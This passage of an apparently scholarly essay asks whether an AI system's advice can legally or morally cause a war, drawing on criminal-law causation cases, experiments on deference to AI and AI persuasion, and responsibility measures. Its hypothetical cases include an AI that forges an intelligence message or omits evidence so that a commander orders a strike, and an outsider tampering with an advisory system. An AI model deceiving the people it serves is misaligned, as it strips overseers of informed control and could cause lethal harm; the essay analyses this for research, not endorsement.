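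"On purpose" is difficult to apply to a system that may have no intentions. A practical substitute is to ask why the system produced the falsehood. The output is an error if its effect on the listener plays no part in the explanation, and deceptive if the system produced it because the resulting false belief would serve a goal. The system in the mistaken report case would have misread the same cargo list for a student with no power to order a strike. The system in the deceiving system case would not have forged a message if a real one would have led to the same attack. A system can also deceive using only true sentences, for example by reporting three intercepts that suggest weapons and leaving out ten that suggest farm machinery.

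The *Kennedy* judges listed both mistake and deception as exceptions, so either an error or a deception can make a decision uninformed. Unlike an honest error, a deception has a candidate for the role of principal behind it.

English courts spent much of 2026 on a related question, whether a person's decision is uninformed if someone else hid their motives. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old man, while wanting him dead, and Farquhar changed his will in Field's favour. Farquhar died in October 2015 after consuming strong whisky and the sedative Dalmane. The trial judge told the jury that giving Farquhar the whisky could be a cause of his death even if he agreed to drink it, unless he knew that Field meant it to kill him. In 2021, appeal judges upheld the murder conviction. They compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a companion promises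 to help but secretly intends to let him drown.

Another panel of the Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning in April 2026. Farquhar knew that he was drinking whisky, and nothing showed that he drank it because he counted on Field to rescue him. LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial* reports that the Supreme Court agreed on 2 December that the trial judge's directions were wrong. Lord Leggatt said that the supplier's intention does not affect whether a decision to drink is informed. Field's barrister had pointed out that, on the opposite view, Field would have been guilty of murder if he had merely handed Farquhar his car keys while secretly wanting him dead, and Farquhar had then died in a traffic accident.

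The appeal judges treated hidden facts differently. They said that if Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, Farquhar's decision to drink would not have been fully informed, because the sedative made the whisky much more dangerous. They also noted that nobody had asked the jury to decide whether Field's deceptions led Farquhar to drink that night. By the same reasoning, an adviser's secret wish for war does not make a leader's decision uninformed, but a false belief about the ship can, if it is why the leader attacked.

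### Whether persuading someone causes the act

The most obvious objection to the traditional argument is that if a leader would have held back without the system's persuasion, that persuasion is a but-for cause of the attack. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood even thought that giving someone a motive for a free act was the original meaning of "cause". The American legal theorist Michael Moore, in *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, lists the intervening act among the "bad reasons" for denying that accomplices cause harm.

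*Moore on Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2008) sets out Moore's reasons for denying that a person's free choice ends an adviser's causal role. Moore argues that exempting free choices would make each of them an uncaused cause, outside the laws that govern everything else. He also holds that causation is transitive, so if advice caused an order and the order caused deaths, the advice caused the deaths. On this view, advisers and commanders may contribute to different degrees but in the same way, and Moore concludes that the law often does not need a separate category of accomplice.

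John Gardner, who taught legal philosophy at Oxford, agreed that persuaders make a causal contribution but thought Moore had lost an important distinction. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner 2007) describes someone who pays a hitman to kill an enemy. Gardner argues that the payment causes the hitman to kill. The hitman could change his mind, but causally that is no different from the wind changing after someone throws a ball. Yet only the hitman is the killer, because to kill is to cause a death other than by contributing to someone else's killing. Gardner finds the same structure in many other verbs, including "torture" and "ignite". Contributions pass along a chain of people but can change in kind, so one person may cause a death while another induces, enables or fails to prevent it.

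"Start a war" may be a verb of this kind. If only those who resort to force can start a war, an AI system that talked a president into attacking caused the president to start a war but did not start one itself. "The AI started the war" would then be false even if the war would not have happened without the AI. This would not excuse the president. As Gardner points out, to say that someone caused another person to do wrong is to confirm that the other person acted as a responsible agent.

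Defenders of the traditional argument can accept much of this, including that persuasion makes a difference, and reply that their claim is about whom courts should hold answerable. The Court of Appeal recounted similar arguments from academic critics of the 2021 ruling in Field's case. These critics value the rule because it stops the criminal law from holding people responsible for acts that were really somebody else's.

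That defence is circular if "caused" only means "should answer for", because causation then cannot be a reason for making someone answer. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, tries to avoid this circularity by separating direct causation, which is a matter of physical fact, from indirect causation, which depends partly on moral argument and may differ between criminal and civil law. In one of his examples, a man stabbed with a bayonet died after others dropped him twice and a medical officer gave him the wrong treatment. The wound was still bleeding when he died, so the stabbing was a direct cause regardless of what the others did.

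A weapon that fires with no human decision can be a direct cause of death in this sense, but a chatbot's report cannot, because it harms nobody until a person acts on it. If Simester is right, whether AI advice legally caused a strike will always depend partly on what lawyers think is fair, and a civil court could reach a different answer from a criminal court.

The traditional argument therefore fails if "cause" means making a difference. It may still succeed as an account of who committed the killing.

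### Pressure, manipulation and partial freedom

Another objection is that the commander's order may not have been fully free and informed. Under the traditional test, an order either meets this standard or does not, but freedom and knowledge come in degrees. A commander who has been awake for thirty hours and has ten seconds to respond to an alert is less free than one with a day to think, even if nobody is threatening either of them.

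Courts have struggled with such cases. In *R v Wallace* (2018), the defendant had thrown sulphuric acid over a man, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain that doctors could not relieve. The man asked for euthanasia, and Belgian doctors lawfully gave him a lethal injection. The trial judge ruled that his request and the doctors' acts were free and voluntary and so broke the chain of causation. The Court of Appeal disagreed and allowed a jury to decide, which acquitted the defendant of murder and manslaughter. The man's request was deliberate and informed, but the attack had left him with terrible alternatives. Similar questions arise when someone dies by suicide after years of domestic abuse, and the UK Supreme Court's case page for *R v Field (Respondent)* (2026) lists three groups that campaign on such deaths among the interveners.

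Courts need a cut-off even where the facts vary by degrees, just as they need an age of adulthood, and they can take account of degrees later, when they decide how severe a punishment should be. But this is a poor reason for an inquiry into a war to adopt a cut-off, because a few extra seconds of thinking time could change the finding from "the advice caused the strike" to "the advice did not cause it", even though the advice and its effect were the same. Researchers have measured how often people defer to AI advice, but those measurements can't determine how much pressure is too much for a decision to count as free.

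The philosopher Derk Pereboom raises a deeper challenge in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). His example is Professor Plum, who murders a woman for selfish reasons. In one version, scientists control Plum's brain from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly. In another, they programmed him at the start of his life. In a third, his community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the last, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything people do. In every version, Plum acts on his own desires, could respond to some reasons against killing and is under no threat. Most people think Plum is not to blame when scientists control his brain. Pereboom argues that no difference between one version and the next is enough to make him blameworthy, and that the ordinary Plum therefore does not deserve blame either.

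Some critics reply that the versions differ in a relevant way, for example because other people control Plum in the early ones and nobody does in the last. Others, including the philosopher Michael McKenna, argue that if Plum meets all the ordinary conditions for responsibility, we should be willing to blame him even when scientists shaped his reasoning.

These replies lead to different judgements about a manipulated leader. Suppose a system prepares a president's daily briefing. Its designers rewarded it for holding the president's attention, so for a year it selects true stories that make a rival state seem more frightening. When the ship appears, the president knows the facts about it, faces no threats and wants to attack. By McKenna's reasoning, the president is fully responsible. By the other reply, it matters whether the briefings count as control by someone else, which is doubtful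 if nobody was aiming at an attack. A traditional lawyer would probably call the order free and informed, since the president knew the facts about the ship and no recognised exception clearly applies. One can reject Pereboom's general conclusion and still think the lawyer's verdict is incomplete, because the president judged those facts in a state of fear that the system had produced.

### The four cases

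In the mistaken report case, the commander's order was free and deliberate but not informed, so it does not end the causal role of the system's output. The same is true of the analyst's decision to pass the output on. Neither person is an innocent agent of a principal, because nobody intended the error.

The result could change if the commander knew how unreliable the report was. If the report were prominently labeled as written by a chatbot, with a warning that one such report in ten was false, and the commander fired without checking, the case would resemble *Kennedy*, where the man knew the danger and took the risk. A software company would probably argue that its warnings made every user's decision informed. That argument would have been weak in the Chinese ship incident, because the chatbot's role was hidden at first and made the report more dangerous to rely on, much as a secretly given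 sedative would have made the whisky more dangerous.

The argued advice case is the easiest for the traditional lawyer. The leader's order is free, deliberate and informed, so it is an intervening act, and a human adviser in the system's place could at most be an accomplice. Gardner would add that the advice still contributed to the deaths through the leader. On Williams's account, persuasion does not become a cause however effective it is. If a system could find an accurate and convincing argument for war for almost any leader, a traditional lawyer would still say that the system caused none of the resulting attacks. That is hard to accept as a description of what happened, even if it is a sensible rule for deciding which leaders to punish.

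The deceiving system case reverses the result. The commander fires because of a forged message and is an innocent agent, or would be if a human had forged it. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in Field's case, the order is uninformed because of the forgery, not because of the system's hidden goal. If the system had pursued the same goal by showing the commander a genuine message, the order would have been as free and informed as in the argued advice case. Whether the system can be the principal, or whether the principal is a person who built or deployed it, depends on whether the system is more than a tool.

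The planted advice case depends on what the outsider planted. If a foreign intelligence service inserted false facts about the ship, the leader is its innocent agent, and the system resembles the bottle on the mantelpiece. If the service only made the system argue more forcefully from true facts, the leader's ignorance of the service's motive would not by itself make the decision uninformed. But leaders usually rely on an adviser to report the arguments against an attack as well as those for it. If the tampering removed the arguments against, the leader was like the weak swimmer, who took a risk because of a false assurance. The foreign service would then be a cause of the strike even though every sentence the leader read was true.

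### The other state's decision to fight back

A strike usually becomes a war only if the other side fights back, so a second decision stands between the advice and the war. Applied strictly, the traditional argument implies that if the attacked state freely chooses to return fire, its choice ends the causal role of both the adviser and the commander. This has the strange result that a state that strikes first never starts a war against an enemy that freely chooses to resist.

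Courts avoid the equivalent result for individuals by denying that self-defence is free in the relevant sense. In *R v Pagett* (1983), a man used a teenage girl as a shield while firing at police, who fired back and killed her. The Court of Appeal held that he had caused her death, because the police's reasonable act of self-defence did not break the chain of causation. The position is less clear when both sides choose to fight. In *R v Durrell-Smith* (2026), two men shot at each other after a quarrel in a Birmingham nightclub. The issue before the UK Supreme Court was when one gunman is criminally liable if the other's bullet hits a bystander.

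If the captain of a Chinese warship had fired at American troops while they were attacking a merchant ship's crew, the decision would have resembled that of the police in *Pagett*, and the false report would have remained a cause of the exchange of fire. If Beijing had waited a week and then bombed an American base, lawyers would have had a stronger case for treating the bombing as a new and free decision, and for saying that the war had causes on both sides.

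The second decision may also rest on a mistake. China would presumably have known what its own ship was carrying, but it might not have known that the Americans were acting on a chatbot's error, and could have taken the boarding for a deliberate attack with more to follow. This ignorance can still matter under Lord Leggatt's reasoning about secret intentions. He said that intentions have physical consequences only through the acts people do to carry them out, and a state under attack has to predict those acts. The same false report could therefore leave both governments uninformed, the American government about the cargo and the Chinese government about the reason for the attack.

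The longer the fighting took to develop, the less the false cargo report would explain it. Simester compares fading causal influence to dropping a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream that later forks. The person chooses where the ball enters the water, but by the time it reaches the fork, the currents determine which channel it takes. After months of reprisals, each carried out for its own reasons, the cargo report might have as little influence over whether the two states went to war. If the shooting began within minutes of the boarding, other causes would have had little time to affect the outcome.

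## How far people defer to an AI system's advice

The argument about intervening acts assumes that the order to fire was the commander's own decision. If officers nearly always do what a machine recommends, the order may be little more than formal approval of its recommendation. Experiments have found both automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject such advice despite evidence that it is reliable. How much people defer seems to depend heavily on whether they can check the advice themselves.

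### Identifying aircraft and choosing targets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to compare the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft with a guide and decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then saw a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

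In the easier rounds, participants could use the guide alone to check whether the advice was correct. When AI advice was wrong, members of the public switched to it an estimated 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and hardly distinguished between human and AI advisers. Training may explain why the cadets differed from the public, but they also had three more years of exposure to AI, since the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

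Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure probably overstates aversion. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it and, judging by the number of trials, seem to have included every easy round with AI advice. Someone who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept the answer would then have counted as averse. The same method would understate automation bias, because people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice would not have counted as following it.

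The public sample came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, although the rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones.

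*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher deference in two experiments. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember how it had been marked. After they answered, a robot gave its own answer, which was random, and they could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases where the robot's differed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, with 423 people, they reversed it in 67.3% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

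These results differ from West Point's partly because Holbrook and colleagues' percentages cover only cases where the robot disagreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues' participants could also compare the aircraft with the guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to rely on a fading memory and never learned whether they had been right. People who gave way to the robot had been less confident in their first answers (about 49 on a 100-point scale) than people who held firm (66). Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting. Their study also had no human adviser for comparison, so it could not show that people defer more to a robot than to a person.

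People can freely choose to defer. Participants rated the robot as more capable at the task than they were, and someone who has forgotten the answer may sensibly rely on a more capable adviser. The participants were wrong about how reliable the robot was, so these experiments give more reason to doubt that such decisions are informed than that they are free. A commander who cannot check a report about a ship's cargo is in a similar position.

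Two experiments found strong evidence that serving military personnel are reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion, according to an abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. Aversion was especially strong when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage, and it fell when the system explained its recommendations. If military personnel become more suspicious of AI advice as the stakes rise, leaders considering a war might be even more suspicious.

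Rejecting a machine's advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Evidence from actual targeting is harder to interpret. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that personnel in Gaza often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets that was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think that early claims that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They attribute how the system was used to the confidence levels that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, deference to Lavender was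 partly a policy decision by commanders, which an experiment on individual operators would miss.

### Persuasion by argument

The experiments on aircraft and missile targets tested whether people accept a machine's factual claims, but in the argued advice case the leader accepts reasons for an attack. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer test with 62 US military cadets, who had spent three months in command exercises with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. The cadets considered an imaginary war with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill 6 million people, to the reverse, which would kill 4 million.

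After written advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The advisers then recommended protecting civilians even if more soldiers died, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again, 16 of them back to their original answers. No group reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they had a second chance to think. But the similar results for robots and humans suggest that a leader who follows an AI system's argument may be no less free than one who follows a general's, and that the order in which advisers speak could matter as much as who they are.

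The largest persuasion experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their views. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The leading models of early 2025 moved average agreement by about 9 to 12 points on that scale, compared with a control group. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

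Models persuaded people best when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The argued advice case assumes that all the system's claims are true, whereas a developer who trained a real system to win arguments might produce one that makes more false claims, even if nobody wanted it to deceive. The researchers also raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9 by generating at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn and sending the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. An outsider who wanted to plant persuasive advice would therefore not need the resources of a leading AI company, but would still need access to the system that advises the leader.

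Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions under their own names, on subjects including nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. One based on information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

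The effect on signing occurred mainly among people who already supported the cause, while the effect on opinions occurred mainly among people who did not. A leader who already favours an attack might likewise order it because a system encouraged them, without changing any belief about whether it is right. An investigator who asked only whether the system had changed the leader's mind would then miss its influence. The encouragement might also have worked through something other than reasons. Several of the approaches that were more effective than information about the issue appealed to people's feelings, self-image or sense of commitment, and a leader influenced in this way would fit the definition of rational persuasion less well.

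Even signing a petition in a study of chatbot persuasion is a poor model for ordering a military strike. Signing takes little effort and kills nobody, and the researchers had paid the participants to take part in the conversation. The participants also had no generals or diplomats to contradict the chatbot. Such objections might make a leader harder to persuade than a survey participant, but a leader whose loyal advisers have all read the same AI-written briefing might be easier to persuade, because their agreement would look like confirmation.

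### What is special about a decision to use force

A small group of political leaders and senior military commanders usually decides whether to resort to force. The participants in these experiments are not much like that group, and averages from thousands of people are weak evidence of what one president would do. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, came closer to this setting by studying US military officers and AI used for strategic decisions. But he studied what shapes officers' trust in such systems, and someone who expresses trust in a questionnaire may still reject the advice in a crisis.

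Secrecy makes advice harder to check because few people can see the intelligence reports behind it, and those who could spot an error may not know that anyone is planning an attack. Secrecy also prevents researchers from observing how leaders use AI advice in a real crisis, so they have to rely on simulations and leaks.

A crisis may also leave little time for questions, but more time helps only if people can use it to find more evidence. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments could look at the unmarked image for as long as they liked, but they still deferred to the robot in most disagreements because the image did not contain the answer. A commander with an hour to reread a false report would have the same problem unless somebody could examine the original manifest.

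Reports also lose information about their sources as they move upwards. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on how uncertain their sources were. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from. She found the Chinese ship incident all too believable because of her own time in intelligence.

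Suppose each officer who checks a false AI output accepts it 8.3% of the time, as the cadets did. If two officers check it independently, both will accept it about 0.7% of the time (0.083 × 0.083). If the second officer sees only the first one's report, and trusts colleagues' reports, the false output will get through about 8.3% of the time. This can happen even if the second officer has no automation bias, because that officer is trusting a colleague rather than the AI.

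Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of someone who refused to believe a machine. In 1983, the Soviet officer was on duty when a computerised early warning system reported an American missile launch. He correctly judged that the alarm was false and did not alert his superiors. If he had passed the warning on, they would have had to decide whether to retaliate against an attack that was not happening. His decision shows that people under pressure can resist a warning system, but it doesn't show how often they do. He also knew that the warning had come from a computer, so he could ask whether the computer had failed. A commander who reads what looks like an ordinary intelligence report has no reason to ask that question.

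### Measuring the human's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a measure that expresses a person's contribution as a number between 0 and 1. It is an average over many decisions, whereas Chockler and Halpern's score describes one set of events. The measure uses entropy, which quantifies uncertainty, to calculate how unpredictable the human's actions remain to someone who already knows what the system recommended.

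Let Y be the system's recommendation and Z the action taken, where each is either "fire" or "hold". H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The human's share is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Suppose the system recommends firing in half of all cases, and the human follows each recommendation 95% of the time. Before seeing the recommendation, an observer can only guess between two equally likely actions, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Afterwards, the uncertainty is

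−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

The human's share is therefore about 0.29. The table gives the share for other rates of agreement.

| How often the human follows the system | Human's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Someone who overrules only 5% of the recommendations still has a share of 29%, rather than 5%, because an observer who knows the recommendation can't tell which ones they will overrule.

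In Douer and Meyer's model of a weapon that needs human approval, a rational operator's share of responsibility falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. They conclude that a human with the final say may still contribute little to the outcome. Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Its predictions correlated strongly with participants' behaviour and with their ratings of their own responsibility. The main exception was that people who were bad at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it. One equation in the paper calculates the remaining uncertainty by mistakenly subtracting the entropy of the human's action, rather than that of the recommendation, from the joint entropy, but this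 does not affect the results in the table.

The measure shows how predictable people are, but not whether they thought about the decision. The share is 0 for a leader who investigates every recommendation and always agrees, for one who signs without reading, and for one who always does the opposite of what the system recommends. It is 1 for a leader who ignores the system and tosses a coin. The measure therefore cannot distinguish the leader in the argued advice case, who weighed the argument, from one who approved the attack automatically. It also gives an overruled recommendation about a minor patrol the same weight as one about a war.

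It also needs a long series of decisions made under stable conditions, which is unrealistic for decisions to start a war. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) proposed two other measures for single events. One compares the probabilities a person should have assigned given all the available information with the probabilities supported by the system's information alone or by the person's own information alone. If everything the commander in the mistaken report case knew about the ship came from the system, the score is 0.

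The other measure is how reasonable the action was given what the person knew. It equals 1 if the person chose the action with the best expected result, and falls towards 0 the worse the chosen action is by comparison. If firing was one unit of value worse than holding fire, the score is about 0.37, and if it was two units worse, about 0.14. The score depends on the size of the unit, and there is no agreed unit for the harm of a war.

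If the report was false but firing was the best choice given what it said, the commander could score 0 for information and 1 for reasonableness. Both scores are calculated with the commander's information held fixed, so they don't measure whether the commander should have asked where the report came from before firing.

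## The difference between a tool and an initiator

A president who has already decided to attack can use a chatbot to find arguments for it. A chatbot can also be the reason a president thinks of attacking. The final order and the rate at which the president follows the system's advice may be the same in both cases. An initiator is the party whose own goal or proposal started the events, while a tool serves someone else's goal. Several tests seem to separate the two, but they often give different results for the same system.

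### Five tests

One way to distinguish a tool from an initiator is by who set the goal. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) uses a distinction drawn by the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch. If someone designs or uses an AI system to commit a crime, the system is a tool and the crime is that person's. If the system learned the harmful behaviour in training, and no programmer or owner told it to behave that way, Abbott and Sarch call the result a "hard AI crime".

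Another test is who chose the means. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) defines three levels of AI agency by who sets the goal and who sets the means. At the low level, a human sets both. At the medium level, the human sets the goal and the system picks the means, as when a user asks for money and the system hacks bank accounts to get it. At the high level, the system sets both.

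These levels measure only autonomy. Carro and Lagnado take their definition of an AI agent from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who also consider how much effect a system can have, how complex its goals are and how many kinds of tasks it can handle. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. The chatbot in the Chinese ship incident could probably discuss almost any subject, but according to the published accounts, it only responded to an analyst's requests.

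A third test is who proposed force first. A leader has already proposed it by asking a system for the best way to sink a ship, but not by asking what to do about the ship.

A fourth test is whether the system would have kept arguing for the strike after the leader refused. A system that accepts the refusal was probably just answering the question, but one that returns with new arguments or evidence is behaving as though the strike were its goal.

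The last test asks whether somebody was using the system to reach the human. The table applies all five to the four test cases.

| Test | Mistaken report | Argued advice | Deceiving system | Planted advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The commander | The leader | The operators set the broad goal, and the system derived the strike from it | The outsider |
| Who chose the means? | The commander | The leader, at the system's suggestion | The system | The outsider, perhaps leaving the arguments to the system |
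| Who first proposed force? | The commander | The system | The commander, after reading the forged message | The system |
| Would the system have kept pressing? | No | The case does not say | Yes | Probably, unless someone found the tampering |
| Was somebody using it to reach the human? | No | No | No | Yes, the outsider |

Only the mistaken report case is easy. The system was a faulty tool by every test.

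The proposal test gives the strangest results. It counts the system in the argued advice case as an initiator, though that system only answered a leader who had asked what to do. It does not count the system in the deceiving system case as one, because a forged message about a ship's cargo need not recommend anything. The commander reads the message and thinks of firing without further prompting. A clever deceiver would prefer this, since people are less suspicious of a plan they believe is their own.

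The persistence test fails in a different way. Persistence is evidence that a system's behaviour is directed at a goal, but not of whose goal it is. The system in the planted advice case might argue for a strike repeatedly, but only because a foreign intelligence service made it do so. Similarly, a guided missile corrects its course when the target turns, and nobody concludes that the missile began the attack.

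The goal test depends on how we describe the goal. In the deceiving system case, the operators told the system to keep a shipping lane open, so it has only medium agency under Carro and Lagnado's scheme. But if a company tells a manager to raise sales and the manager bribes a customer, we would normally say the bribery was the manager's idea. For the same reason, it is better to ask who introduced the aim of using force than who set the final goal. By that standard, the deceiving system initiated the strike, even though its operators set the goal that the strike served.

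### Intention without a mind

This conclusion assumes that one can tell what a system is aiming at. Many computer scientists avoid saying that AI systems intend anything, because the word suggests a mind. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition based on the reasons for a choice. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so growth is what she intends. In general, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent:

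value of the chosen action ≤ value of the alternative with the outcome guaranteed

The guaranteed outcomes must include nothing unnecessary, so that side effects do not count as intended.

In the deceiving system case, suppose the system scores 1 if the shipping lane opens and 0 if it stays blocked. If it forges the message, the commander sinks the ship and the lane opens, so it scores 1. If it reports honestly, nobody fires and the lane stays blocked, so it scores 0. If the commander were going to sink the ship whatever the system reported, honest reporting would also score 1. Forgery has an advantage only when it is needed to cause the strike, so the system intended the strike.

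By this definition, however, the system did not intend the crew's deaths. If the crew were certain to die of an illness while their ship went on blocking the lane, honest reporting would still score 0, and the system would still do better by forging the message. In the mistaken report case, it did not intend the strike either, because guaranteeing a strike would not have changed how it read the cargo list.

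Investigators usually can't see what a system values, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour alone. They told OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". When the user suggested a banana for breakfast, GPT-4 agreed and stopped trying. When the user suggested an apple, GPT-4 steered the conversation towards a yellow fruit that monkeys love. This difference in behaviour is evidence that it intended to get the user to say "banana".

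An investigator could run a similar test on the system that advised a leader, telling one copy that the leader had already ordered the strike and another that the leader had refused. If the first copy stopped producing alarming intelligence and the second produced more, the system was probably aiming for the strike.

Such a test can give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make a bomb, but Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Similarly, a system told that a strike is under way could become more cautious for reasons unrelated to its earlier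 aim.

The banana experiment also shows that a system can intend an outcome without initiating it. GPT-4 met the definition of intention, but the researchers had given it the goal, so a system that passes the behavioural test may still be a tool.

Ashton starts from criminal law and reaches a notion of intention that is wider in one respect, because it includes some side effects. Courts distinguish direct intent, where the outcome is the person's purpose, from oblique intent, where it is a side effect that the person knows is virtually certain. Someone who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance may not be aiming to kill the passengers, but the law can still treat their deaths as intended. In the case of the deceiving system, the crew's deaths would be obliquely intended if the system predicted them. Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to do harm through oblique intent than through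 direct intent.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* also requires a system to have aims, plans and a model of what its actions will cause before it can intend anything. Some systems learn which actions earn a reward without explicitly predicting the results, and it is hard to say what such a system foresaw. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), however, proposes definitions that can apply even if nobody knows what the system is trying to maximise. An investigator who hadn't discovered the system's goal could then still ask whether it predicted the deaths.

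### Whether an initiator must be a moral agent

In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) argues that present AI systems are tools of the people and states that use them. She holds that most states and many companies are moral agents, meaning they can have duties and deserve blame, because they can deliberate, examine their own reasons and past conduct, and act on the result. Her argument does not depend on consciousness, since she counts states as moral agents although no state is conscious.

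Erskine thinks the main obstacle for a machine is its lack of autonomy. The Phalanx naval defence system can search for incoming targets, track them and fire without human help, but she calls this autonomy only "in a very weak sense". The system reacts to its surroundings and cannot question its instructions. A machine's acts would be its own only if it could evaluate and revise the code and algorithms that guide it, and could choose to do otherwise for its own reasons. She calls this reflexive autonomy. Until a machine has it, she argues, its plans and preferences remain those of its engineers, programmers and operators. She finds no current system that meets this standard and takes no position on whether one ever could.

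If an initiator must be able to bear responsibility, no present AI system can be one. The deceiving system would then be a tool that its operators had directed badly.

One can accept that machines deserve no blame and still hold that they can initiate a conflict. Erskine points out that very young children are not moral agents, but a two-year-old can start a fight between siblings by snatching a toy, without being anyone's tool. Being an initiator in this causal sense requires only behaviour directed at a goal that did not come from somebody else.

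The claim that a machine's preferences remain those of its makers is also doubtful. Ward and colleagues discuss a system that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and kept running to the end. It had learned a goal that no engineer had chosen, even though it had no reflexive autonomy.

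Erskine could reply that the engineers are still answerable for a goal that their training produced by accident. That may be right, but they can be answerable for a goal they didn't have, just as a company may have to answer for a military strike that nobody there wanted. Her argument gives good reason to deny that a deceiving system is to blame for the deaths, but much less reason to deny that the strike began with the system.

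The standard of reflexive autonomy is open to question, because people do not choose their upbringing and few could change their basic preferences at will. Erskine accepts that human reasoning is limited and that the threshold for moral agency is modest. She would need to explain why a machine must be able to revise its algorithms to be a moral agent when a person need not be able to revise their temperament. The explanation may be that people can at least criticise their own reasons and sometimes act against them, and this ability is probably the part of her standard that matters.

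### Whether models lean towards force

If language models tend to favour force regardless of what their users want, a system could plausibly initiate a strike that nobody intended. Researchers have tested for this tendency by asking models to play a state's leader or to advise one.

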